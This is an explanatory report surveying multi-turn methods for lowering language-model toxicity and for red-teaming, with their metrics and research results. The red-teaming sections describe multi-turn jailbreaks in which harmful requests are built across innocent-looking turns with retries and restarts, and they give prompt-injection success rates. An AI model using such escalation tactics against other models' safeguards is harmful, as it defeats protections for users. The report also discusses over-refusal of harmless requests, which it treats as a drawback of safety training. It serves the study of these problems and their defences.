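# Multi-turn iterative methods for reducing harmful outputs and for red-teaming language models

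## What is a multi-turn loop, and how is harmful text measured?

Multi-turn iterative methods run a language model in a loop, feeding each step's output into the next. AI safety researchers use these loops to make a model's output less harmful and to red-team models. In the first use, a critic, often the model itself, points out what is harmful in a draft, and the model rewrites it. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find and fix its failures.

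A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers that developers set by training the program on a great deal of text. The text a user supplies is the prompt. In a chat, the software sends the model the latest message and everything that came before it (the conversation history), and the reply depends on all of it.

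A model fresh from this first training will continue almost any text, including abusive or dangerous text. Developers therefore train it further on examples and ratings of good behaviour, and this safety training is why a chatbot declines to help build a bomb. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of red-teaming research, describes the usual aim as a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. These goals can conflict, since a model trained too heavily toward harmlessness may refuse to tell a programmer how to "kill" a stuck process. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and it is one of the lasting drawbacks of making models safer.

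### Three loops

The literature uses "multi-turn" and "multi-round" for at least three different procedures.

*Self-Refine* (2023) sets out the basic pattern for rewriting a single output. A model writes a draft and is then prompted to comment on it. The same model is then given the draft and comments and prompted to improve the text. Commenting and rewriting alternate until a stopping condition is met, and the model's weights don't change. The method isn't specific to safety (the paper's examples include making a chat reply livelier and a piece of code faster), but it is easy to adapt by prompting the model to comment on anything offensive or dangerous in the draft.

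Red-teaming by conversation repeats something else. Here an attacker model, or a person, writes a message to the target model, the one whose safety is under test, then reads the reply and writes the next message in the light of it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing such tests, write one step as

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

where qₜ is the message at turn t, Hₜ₋₁ is the history of all earlier messages and replies, and rₜ is what the target model M answers. The new message and reply then join the history. That last step is what separates a conversation from a string of unrelated prompts, because a harmful request can take shape across the history while each message looks innocent by itself. After every reply an evaluator scores it, and a control rule decides whether the test goes on to the next turn, retries the current one, goes back to an earlier point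 or stops.

The remaining loop alternates between attacks and retraining. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had an attacker model write a batch of test prompts and a target model answer them. Two scoring models rated each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training data for the attacker, while answers that scored well on both counts became training data for the target. The updated models then repeated the process, for four rounds in all.

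| Loop | What repeats | What goes back in | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Criticism and revision of one output | The last draft and the comments on it | The text |
| Conversing with a target model | A message and its reply | The conversation history, often with a score for the last reply | The conversation |
| Attacking and retraining | A batch of attacks, followed by training | Prompts and answers, sorted by score | The weights of the target model, and often of the attacker model |

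In this report, a turn is one message and its reply within a conversation, and a round is one full pass of a loop, such as one critique and rewrite or one cycle of attack and retraining. Papers use "round" in both senses. The "multi-round" in MART's full title refers to its four cycles of training, and each attack in it is a single message. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "multi-round" for dialogues of up to five turns, which it nests inside three cycles of retraining. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026), each of up to five "rounds" extends the same dialogue, so these rounds are not comparable to MART's four.

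### Toxicity and other harms

In this research, "toxicity" has a fairly narrow meaning that comes from a tool called Perspective API. This free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which closes at the end of 2026, gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, stress that this is different from hate speech, which targets people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. For example, insulting a stranger's driving is toxic but is not hate speech.

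Classifiers have more trouble with harmful text that sounds polite. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, separate explicit toxicity (slurs, threats, profanity) from implicit toxicity, which presents demeaning stereotypes as reasonable opinions. They used ToxiGen for the implicit kind. It is a collection of 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, designed to avoid slurs and sound polite.

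Researchers disagree somewhat about what the number between 0 and 1 means. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, read it as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic, unlike any real body of text, so the score reflects the classifier's confidence assuming that mix. The score doesn't measure severity under either reading, so a text at 0.8 is not twice as bad as a text at 0.4. The dispute matters less for someone who only wants to know whether a rewrite scored lower than its draft.

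Toxicity is also only a small part of what a model can do wrong. Lin and colleagues describe one classification that divides the risks into 5 areas, 12 types and 61 specific harms. A polite, well-organised guide to breaking into a company's network contains nothing rude for a toxicity classifier to detect, while a harmless joke full of swearing may score high. A method that lowers toxicity scores may therefore leave dangerous help untouched, so results on toxicity are weak evidence about dangerous help, and vice versa.

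### The RealToxicityPrompts test

Gehman and colleagues studied how easily a model produces toxic text when completing someone else's sentence. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them for toxicity with Perspective. Toxic sentences are rare online, so they drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, about 100,000 in total. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt, with an average length of just under 12 tokens. About 22,000 of these prompts are toxic by the 0.5 threshold.

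The model under test writes up to 20 tokens to continue each prompt. Because generation involves chance, it does so 25 times per prompt, and Perspective scores every continuation. Two measures summarise the result:

- **Expected maximum toxicity**: the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. It describes how bad the worst outputs are.
- **Toxicity probability**: the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. It describes how widely toxic output turns up.

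An example with invented scores, four prompts and only five continuations each, shows how the two work.

| Prompt | Scores of five continuations | Highest | Any at 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08, 0.15 | 0.62 | Yes |
| B | 0.02, 0.04, 0.11, 0.07, 0.06 | 0.11 | No |
| C | 0.30, 0.48, 0.21, 0.35, 0.26 | 0.48 | No |
| D | 0.12, 0.91, 0.55, 0.09, 0.33 | 0.91 | Yes |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.11 + 0.48 + 0.91) / 4 = 0.53, and the toxicity probability is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Only 3 of the 20 continuations reach 0.5, and the average of all 20 scores is about 0.25. Both standard measures are based on the worst of several continuations, so they indicate much more toxicity than a typical output has.

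The real figures follow the same pattern. On the non-toxic prompts, GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48%. On the toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 88%. The much larger GPT-3 did no better, at 0.52 and 50% on the non-toxic prompts. Both were bare text predictors without safety training and have long since been replaced. Surana and colleagues later gave the same small GPT-2 one try per prompt instead of 25, and about 4.2% of its continuations of non-toxic prompts passed the threshold. The gap between 4.2% and 48% comes mostly from the number of tries. If every prompt carried the same 4.2% risk on each try, 25 tries would produce at least one toxic continuation for about 66% of prompts. The measured figure is lower, as expected if the risk is concentrated in certain prompts, but Jigsaw also retrained the classifier between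 the two measurements, so the comparison is rough.

The number of samples is thus part of the measure, because the maximum over 25 continuations tends to be higher than the maximum over 10 from the same model. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual successor, uses 10 continuations per prompt and adds the average score. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports the share of all outputs that are toxic, the single highest score and the mean of the 50 worst. Scores from tests built so differently do not belong in one ranking.

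### Attack success rate

Red-teaming studies need a different measure because they are often looking for dangerous help. The test begins with a list of goals, each describing one harmful output that the target model should not produce. A judge then decides whether an output is harmful in the way the goal describes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function that takes a reply and the original harmful request and returns 1 or 0. The judge can be a person or software. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which 39 used a trained classifier, 35 a language model with written instructions, 14 a list of refusal phrases whose absence counts as success, and 13 human annotators. Papers frequently combined these methods.

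A judge needs a rule for which replies to count. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used set of test goals, counts a reply that does what the goal describes, even if it comes with warnings. It excludes replies that only discuss the harmful behaviour and harmful text that doesn't match the goal. Wan and colleagues note that a judge can assess either whether the model did as it was told or whether the output could plausibly hurt anyone. Their own guideline uses both criteria. Steps for weapons or hacking count even if they would fail, but a fake news story counts only if it could mislead someone. Judges that apply these criteria differently will disagree about the same reply.

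The attack success rate is the share of test goals for which the judge rules that the target model produced the harmful output. Of the 76 papers, 66 report it. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the name is slightly misleading, because the rate counts goals, not attacks. Suppose a test has 10 goals and allows three tries at each. If the judge counts 12 of the 30 replies as successes, and those 12 cover six goals, the attack success rate is 60% (six of 10 goals), not 40% (12 of 30 replies).

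This version of the rate is success within k attempts: a goal counts if any of up to k tries succeeds. It has the same form as the toxicity probability over 25 samples, and the same sensitivity to counting. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90, although no single attempt is more effective.

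Real attempts seldom follow this formula. The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 against prompt injection, a related kind of attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula would give 38% for ten and over 99% for a hundred. The shortfall suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some test cases and fail in others however often the attacker tries, a difference that a one-attempt rate doesn't show. Later models are harder to break, but repeated attempts still raise the success rate. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures from July 2026 of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6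 Sol, and 2.0% within 15 for Claude Opus 5.

A larger k can also lower the reported success rate. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), raising k makes the check on each attack stricter, to weed out prompts that passed once by luck, and the rate can drop sharply as k goes from 1 to 10.

In a multi-turn test, one attempt can span many turns, most of them harmless, and still count as a single success or failure. These tests therefore need an interaction budget, which limits the number of turns, retries and restarts. In a retry, the attacker rewords the current message after a poor reply. In a restart, the attacker drops some or all of the conversation and begins again from an earlier point. Zhang and colleagues ran the same attacks under two budgets and calculated success rates over 159 HarmBench goals. The larger budget followed each attack's original design and allowed up to 50 interactions with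 the target model per goal. The smaller one allowed up to 10, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

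## Can a model make its own text less toxic by rewriting it repeatedly?

Small and older language models can usually lower the toxicity score of their own text when prompted to, and most of the drop comes from the first rewrite. Researchers disagree more about why this works and whether the model recognises what was wrong with the draft.

### The Self-Refine loop

*Self-Refine* gives the rewriting loop in a precise form. It needs a model M, the user's input x, and three prompts, for drafting (p_gen), commenting (p_fb) and revising (p_refine). With ‖ meaning "followed by", the steps are:

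1. Write a draft: y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)
2. Comment on the current version: fbₜ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ yₜ)
3. Check the stopping rule, stop(fbₜ, t). If it holds, return yₜ.
4. Otherwise revise, and go back to step 2: yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

Rewriting can stop after a fixed number of rounds or in response to a signal in the feedback, such as a score the model gives its own text. The experiments allowed at most four rounds. The revision prompt includes every earlier draft and comment to keep the model from repeating its mistakes, so the model has more text to process each round.

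Much depends on the feedback in step 2. The feedback prompt includes sample comments that point to a particular phrase and propose a change. None of the seven test tasks measured toxicity, but one of them, rewriting a review so that praise becomes criticism or the reverse, is fairly close to detoxification. ChatGPT scored 43.2 on that task with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. On mathematics problems the loop added 0.2 points at most, because the model rarely found its own errors (in 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good). The average gain across all seven tasks was about 20 points, and the early rounds produced the largest improvements.

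### A general instruction to be less toxic

Many detoxification experiments use a simpler loop. Every round repeats one general instruction, to judge the last version and write a less toxic one, and nothing tells the model which words are the problem. This is self-correction in the strict sense, with no information from outside the model. (Other loops bring in a classifier's score or a written rule.)

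The idea goes back to *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), which found that models with at least about 22 billion parameters (the weights described above) could avoid harmful outputs when told to. This ability typically grew with model size and with training on human feedback. Later experiments found similar behaviour in much smaller models.

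Krishna (2023), in *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models*, tested repeated rewriting on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, using the RealToxicityPrompts items labelled "challenging". The first prompt asked for a non-toxic completion, and each later prompt asked for a less toxic version. Krishna ran seven rounds, the most that fit in the model's input, and scored the results for toxicity with Perspective.

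After one round, the mean toxicity score fell from 0.31 to 0.18 at a temperature of 0.1, and from 0.27 to 0.17 at 0.8. (Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is.) Most of the decline came in the early rounds. About 70% of the samples improved in the first round and about 10% got worse. The share getting worse rose in later rounds but stayed below the share improving. Krishna calls this "self-doubt", but the rise has a possible explanation that doesn't involve doubt. A model that must produce a new version every round will also rewrite text that was already mild, and some of those versions will score as more toxic.

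The starting scores already reflect a request for non-toxic text, so the drop measures the added effect of asking again. The scored sentence included the original prompt, which limits how far the score can drop. In one example, the score stayed above 0.7 through all seven rounds because the prompt contained an insult. In another, the score fell from above 0.8 to 0.1 in one round, but the reply contained two versions, one with the offensive opening and one without, and 0.1 seems plausible only for the version without it.

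Krishna also had the model recheck its answers to factual multiple-choice questions, and accuracy fell sharply. At first, about 45% of answers changed from right to wrong and only about 15% from wrong to right. The results may differ because a model asked to make text less toxic is told which way to change it and can comply without finding an error, while a model asked to check its facts has to work out whether the answer should change at all.

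### How many rounds help?

*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports ten rounds of detoxification with a version of Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Toxicity fell and then levelled off, on average within about six rounds. Results on multiple-choice tests of social bias settled after one round, as did results on a task in which the model judged whether its own earlier reply was harmful.

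They attribute the difference to free text being more complex than multiple-choice answers. The instructions probably contributed too. In the multiple-choice tasks, the model was told to keep its answer if it was confident, but in the detoxification task it was told to write a less toxic version every time.

*Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports toxicity scores after each round for six small models. Each model completed 500 toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts and revised each completion four times. The scores average the results of two classifiers. Neither is Perspective, so the scores aren't comparable with Krishna's.

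| Model | First draft | After round 1 | After round 4 | Share of the total fall in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-2.6B | 0.633 | 0.364 | 0.311 | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.268 | 0.072 | 0.046 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.650 | 0.244 | 0.218 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.573 | 0.191 | 0.154 | 91% |
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | 0.222 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 91% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 0.238 | 0.105 | 0.078 | 83% |

Later rounds still help a little. Mistral's toxicity fell from 0.072 after the first round to 0.046, a drop of over a third. But the first prompt in this experiment only asked for a completion, without mentioning toxicity. Asking for non-toxic text at the start may therefore have achieved some of the large first-round reduction without any rewriting.

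### The "moral concept" explanation

Liu and colleagues explain the levelling off in terms of the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. In their account, the instruction activates a "moral concept" in the hidden states, which makes the model less uncertain about what to write, and the text stops changing much from one round to the next.

To measure the concept they used a probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states. They trained it on comments from a Jigsaw dataset, and it was 91% accurate. The weights it learned for one class define a direction, and the cosine similarity between that direction and a hidden state (how closely the two lists of numbers point the same way) indicates how toxic or harmless the model's internal representation is. They estimated uncertainty by how much the model's possible outputs differ in meaning, ignoring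 mere differences of wording. An equation connects the two:

p(yₜ | xₜ, θ) = p(yₜ | C_p, xₜ, θ) · p(C_p | xₜ, θ) + p(yₜ | C_n, xₜ, θ) · p(C_n | xₜ, θ)

Here xₜ is the conversation up to round t, yₜ is the output, θ stands for the model's weights, and C_p and C_n are the moral and immoral concepts. As an invented example, suppose a mild sentence has a probability of 0.9 when the moral concept is active and 0.2 when the immoral one is. If both concepts are equally likely, the sentence has a probability of 0.55. If the instruction raises the moral concept's probability to 0.9, the sentence's probability rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.83.

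The equation is correct but gives the argument little support, because it is the ordinary rule for splitting a probability into cases and would hold even if the instructions had no effect. Liu and colleagues also call the left-hand side "uncertainty", but it is the probability of one output, while uncertainty depends on how probability is spread over all possible outputs. Experiments are needed to find out whether the concept grows stronger and uncertainty falls.

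In Liu and colleagues' experiments, both measures settled over the rounds. They also trained a second classifier to predict, from the change in the probe's readings between two rounds, whether uncertainty had gone up or down, and it was right about 83% of the time. They take this as support for a causal link. But the probe's readings and uncertainty both drift over the rounds, so either would help to predict the other even if neither caused it. The toxicity scores also levelled off before uncertainty reached its minimum, which doesn't quite fit the causal explanation. Liu and colleagues reply that a moderate fall in uncertainty is enough to steady the output.

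Another experiment is harder to reconcile with their conclusions. At rounds 2, 5 and 8 they replaced the usual instruction with a harmful one, and the probe immediately detected much more toxicity, whatever instructions had come before. Yet they attribute "irreversibility" to the activated concept. They may mean only that it doesn't reverse while the instructions stay the same, which is a much weaker claim. A simpler reading is that the hidden states follow the latest instruction. The result gives no evidence that several rounds of good instructions protect a model against a later harmful one.

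They also write that self-correction offers "convergence guarantees", but their evidence is a set of curves that flatten within the rounds tested. A guarantee would need a proof that the changes shrink to zero under stated conditions. Flattening is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, because a toxicity score can't go below zero, so a score that keeps falling has to level off eventually. An average can stay steady even while individual texts keep getting better and worse, as some of Krishna's did.

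Lee and colleagues come closer to a causal test. They recorded the difference in the model's hidden states between the first draft and the first rewrite, averaged it over 200 prompts, and added the average to the hidden states as the model processed new prompts that didn't ask for any correction. In all six models, this lowered toxicity more than the correction prompt did. The comparison favors the method somewhat, since they tried many layers and strengths and plotted the best result for each model. The recorded difference also pointed partly in the same direction as the general difference between toxic and non-toxic texts. The match was weaker when the instruction was only to be more concise.

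Their explanation is that the instruction steers the hidden states toward less toxic text, which doesn't require any gradual fall in uncertainty. A harmful instruction would then steer them the other way, which fits what Lee and colleagues found when they told the six models to make harmless completions toxic. Mean scores rose from below 0.04 to between 0.60 and 0.88 in a single round, so the ability to rewrite on request doesn't by itself protect against harmful output.

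### Is the correction superficial?

A model told to make its draft less toxic might comply without identifying the offensive part. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, argued that models do this and called moral self-correction "superficial". They examined Mistral-7B's rewrites of 300 RealToxicityPrompts items. The model tended to keep the toxic phrase and add mild text after it, and they found similar behaviour in 87% of the items. In one example, a news sentence quoted a footballer's insult, and the model kept the quotation through three rounds while adding sentences about an apology and the effect on the team. A classifier that scores the whole passage may rate the longer version as less toxic even though every offensive word is still there.

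Their other evidence comes from hidden states and is less convincing. On a scale from 0 to 2, the similarity to toxicity in the later layers was about 0.98 at best and 1.03 at worst, which they consider too small a change for real correction. However, when they put the correct answer into the instruction in a test of bias, the model got every question right while its hidden states still showed considerable "immorality". Since the measure can stay high even when the behaviour is perfect, a high reading is weak evidence about whether a correction was real.

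*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) took a more direct approach by asking the model to pick the less toxic of two versions drawn at random from the same series of rewrites. Mistral-7B's accuracy was lower than the share of texts it had made less toxic. This counts against Krishna's remark that models are "nearly flawless" at evaluating toxicity, which was based on falling scores rather than a test of recognition. The test may be a little harsh, though, because rewriting counted as successful if the last version scored lower than the first, while the model had to compare versions that could be nearly identical.

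The same gap appears with stereotypes. In *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) looked at cases where a model had corrected a biased answer, and asked the model whether a text expressed a stereotype about a given group. It answered correctly in 63% to 67% of these cases, depending on the kind of stereotype. Guessing would get about half right, since the question was yes or no.

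This matters more when the harm is hard to see, as with a politely worded stereotype, because the model has to find the problem before it can remove it. It matters little if the user only wants milder text and the rewriting produces it.

### Do stronger models do better?

The toxicity results so far come from GPT-3.5 and models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The evidence on stronger models is mixed and mostly about other tasks.

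*Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral* (Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment most relevant to toxicity. The researchers collected 927 French sentences that three models had all translated into English, 445 of them offensive, and asked each model to reconsider its translation. The models corrected unsafe translations by withholding them rather than rewriting them. GPT-4o-mini blocked 75.8% of the unsafe translations and kept 97.8% of the safe ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash blocked only 36.3% of the unsafe ones, and the small Llama 3.2 did worst overall. GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 86.8% depending on how the prompt was worded.

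Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini screen the French sentences without seeing its own translations, a comparison most other studies lack. It caught unsafe sentences as well as it did with the translations, but kept only 82.9% of the safe ones. Reviewing its own output therefore mainly reduced how often the model blocked harmless text. Gemini did better without the review.

Models that start out well have less to gain from a second look. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses this in a formula for questions with right and wrong answers:

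change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

A is the accuracy of the first answers, R is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and H is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. The same arithmetic applies to toxicity if each draft counts as either toxic or not. Suppose revision fixes 80% of toxic drafts and makes 1% of clean ones toxic. If half the drafts are toxic, revision reduces the toxic share from 50% to 10.5%. If only 2% are toxic, it reduces the share to about 1.4%, and if it made 2% of clean drafts toxic instead of 1%, the toxic share would rise.

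Zhang tested 29 open models on reading comprehension, arithmetic and causal reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's arithmetic accuracy from 17.4% to 43.0%, but also made 19.1% of the model's originally correct answers wrong. In a separate comparison of prompts, those that pushed harder for a change spoiled more answers than they fixed.

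Self-correction can also considerably worsen a model's performance on bias tests. In *Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), asking four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to correct themselves lowered their average scores across six fairness tests and two reasoning tests by 6.5 to 13.5 points. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.6 to 63.7 on BBQ, a test on which the earlier studies of moral self-correction mostly found improvements. The studies used different models and prompts, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they show that self-correction doesn't reliably make a model fairer. After Feng and colleagues trained a model specifically to correct biased reasoning, self-correction no longer lowered its score, and raised it by up to half a point.

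More capable models seem to avoid most of the damage but gain little. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models one chance to revise. Revision helped most clearly on logic puzzles, where answers are easy to check, and removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Google's Gemini Pro models had the strongest first answers and mostly gained only a point or two. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at a word game with no single right answer, where it replaced its first clue about 99% of the time. Toxicity falls somewhere between these tasks, since slurs are easier to check for than insinuations.

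*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing open-ended writing. It scores answers to 1,000 problems, including essays and legal questions, against a checklist that the model isn't shown. Over five attempts with no guidance, the scores of 34 models changed by −2.5 to +2.6 points. GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 18.7% to 20.8%. When Lee and colleagues told Claude which checklist items it had missed, its score reached 98.4%.

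## Does outside feedback make rewriting more effective?

Outside feedback usually makes rewriting more effective, but how much is uncertain. Such feedback includes any information the rewriting model receives from a classifier, another model or a written rule. In RefineBench, Claude improved when it was given a list of the items it had missed, but that list nearly gave away the answers. In experiments on harmful text, the feedback is much less complete and often comes from the same classifier that scores the result.

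### Feedback from a toxicity classifier

The simplest kind of outside feedback is a score. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) sent each draft to Perspective, which scored its overall toxicity and six attributes such as insult and profanity. The software turned the highest attribute score into a short comment, such as "the text has 39% toxicity of insult", and the model wrote a new version with that comment in its prompt. The loop stopped when the overall score fell below 0.10, or after four rounds.

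They tested the loop on 1,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations each. For comparison, they ran it without Perspective and had the model estimate the toxicity scores itself.

| Model | Source of the score | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No rewriting | 0.325 | 19.2% |
| ChatGPT | Perspective | 0.173 | 4.0% |
| ChatGPT | The model itself | 0.339 | 22.3% |
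| text-davinci-003 | No rewriting | 0.344 | 21.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | Perspective | 0.180 | 4.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | The model itself | 0.353 | 22.7% |

In CRITIC, rewriting with Perspective's scores cut ChatGPT's toxicity probability by 79%, while using ChatGPT's own scores made the result slightly worse. Krishna found that GPT-3.5 could make its text milder without outside help, but the task was different. Krishna used prompts that tend to produce toxic text and asked for a less toxic version every time. Most of the drafts in CRITIC were already mild, so the model had to identify the few toxic ones, and it was unlikely to change those if it underrated their toxicity.

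The comparison is a good one because it changes only the source of the score. However, Perspective's scores served as the feedback, determined when rewriting stopped and measured the final text. A rewrite that falls below 0.10 because the classifier misses a veiled insult counts as a success, so the measured gain is probably larger than the real one. The question-answering results in the same paper don't have this problem, because the feedback came from a search engine and the scores from an answer key. ChatGPT's score for overlap with the correct answer rose by 7.7 points with the search engine and by 2.3 without it. Text-davinci-003's score rose by 5.6 points with the search engine and didn't improve without it.

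A classifier can also do its work in advance, by supplying the training data for a model that specialises in rewriting. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, trained such a model and called it a corrector. The probability that the whole system produces a text y from a prompt x is

p(y | x) = Σ p₀(y₀ | x) · p_θ(y | y₀, x)

where p₀ is the model that writes the draft y₀, p_θ is the corrector, and the sum runs over all possible drafts. Nobody had to write sample corrections, because the training procedure finds them among the models' own outputs:

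1. The first model writes several outputs for each prompt, and Perspective scores them.
2. The software pairs outputs for the same prompt and treats the less toxic one as a correction of the other.
3. It picks pairs with a probability proportional to exp(α × improvement + β × similarity) and trains the corrector on them.
4. The corrector rewrites some of the outputs, Perspective scores the new versions, and the process returns to step 2 with a larger pool.

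The similarity term trains the corrector to edit the draft instead of replacing it. In an invented example, a draft has a toxicity score of 0.8, and α and β are both 5. One candidate correction has a toxicity score of 0.1 and a similarity to the draft of 0.2. Another has a toxicity score of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.8. Their weights are exp(4.5) and exp(6.5), so the second appears in the corrector's training data about seven times as often, even though it is more toxic.

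Welleck and colleagues used GPT-2 Large as both generator and corrector and allowed up to three corrections. On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.527 to 0.171 and toxicity probability from 52% to 2.6%. The corrector also lowered the toxicity of text from the much larger GPT-3, from 0.182 to 0.025 on what appears to be the probability measure.

The trained corrector doesn't need Perspective at run time. Adding it to name the worst attribute of each draft lowered toxicity probability only a little further, from 2.6% to 2.0%. The corrector had therefore already learned most of what the outside feedback provided. The concern about scoring applies here too, since the corrector learned to lower Perspective scores and was then evaluated on them.

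### Several critics, or one that can rewind

*N-CRITICS* (Mousavi, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023) combined feedback from Perspective and three 13-billion-parameter chatbots into one prompt. One of those chatbots was also the main model, which rewrote its own text up to four times using the feedback. The mean toxicity of its outputs on 1,700 non-toxic prompts fell from 0.213 to 0.068.

Their results table doesn't show which method works best, though they conclude that theirs is better. It lists this 0.068, a plain mean, beside CRITIC's 0.173 and the corrector's 0.171, which are averages of the worst of 25 continuations. A plain mean would be much lower for the same texts.

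Mousavi and colleagues found that toxicity fell as the number of critics rose. They report that the gains level off beyond four critics, but their plot doesn't go past four. More critics help only if they can find the problem. On factual questions, comments from the 13-billion-parameter chatbots didn't help and sometimes made answers worse, so the researchers switched to 70-billion-parameter critics.

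Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, changed the timing of the evaluation instead of its source. The model judges its own text, so this is self-correction, but it judges unfinished text and can take back what it has just written. The procedure works like this:

1. The model proposes several short continuations of the text so far.
2. The software chooses one to explore, favouring continuations that have scored well or that it has seldom tried.
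3. The model answers a multiple-choice question about whether the text is now harmful. "Harmless" counts as +1 and "harmful" as −1, and the model answers twice with the options swapped to cancel any preference for the first option.
4. The software updates the average scores, rewinds to the starting point and explores again.
5. After enough attempts it keeps the continuation it has visited most often and moves on to the next piece of text.

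The choice in step 2 goes to the continuation with the highest value of

v + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

where v is the average score of texts that begin this way, p is the probability the model gives the continuation, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to all the candidates, and c is a constant, which they set to 2. Suppose continuation A has a probability of 0.6 and has scored −1 in three visits, while B has a probability of 0.2, a starting value of 0 and no visits. A's total is about −0.48 and B's is about 0.69. The search therefore tries B next, although the model considers A three times as likely.

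The method's effect depended heavily on model size. With GPT-4 as judge, the share of harmless answers rose from 82.2% to 97.0% for LLaMA 30B, but only from 64.4% to 69.3% for LLaMA 7B. When judging its own text, the larger model was correct about 81% of the time and the smaller one 52%, which is close to guessing. Human raters also found an improvement for LLaMA-2 13B, whose share of harmless answers rose from 89.5% to 96.6%.

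RAIN's rewinding was far more efficient than writing whole answers and choosing among them. RAIN took about four times as long as ordinary generation. When LLaMA 30B instead wrote 500 answers and picked the one it rated highest, it took 500 times as long, and only 88.1% of the chosen answers were harmless. RAIN also made some automated attacks less successful, but Li and colleagues don't claim that it would withstand an attacker who adapted to it.

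### Written principles

A score shows how bad a text is but gives little guidance on what to write instead. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used written principles to provide that guidance. They began with a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. In each round, the model criticised its last reply using one of 16 principles, chosen at random, and then rewrote the reply. The prompts also included sample critiques and revisions, because the model sometimes wrote a critique when asked for a revision, or vice versa.

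Three preference models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which of two replies people would prefer, scored the replies over four rounds of revision. The scores from the model trained on harmlessness comparisons rose with every revision, while those from the model trained on helpfulness comparisons fell. The third model, trained on both kinds of comparison, also gave higher scores after each revision.

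The case for running all four rounds is fairly weak. Bai and colleagues read examples and found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, while the benefit of later revisions was less obvious. They also warn that preference scores become less reliable at high values, where the later revisions fall. Using more principles didn't improve the harmlessness score, though they believed it made the revisions more varied.

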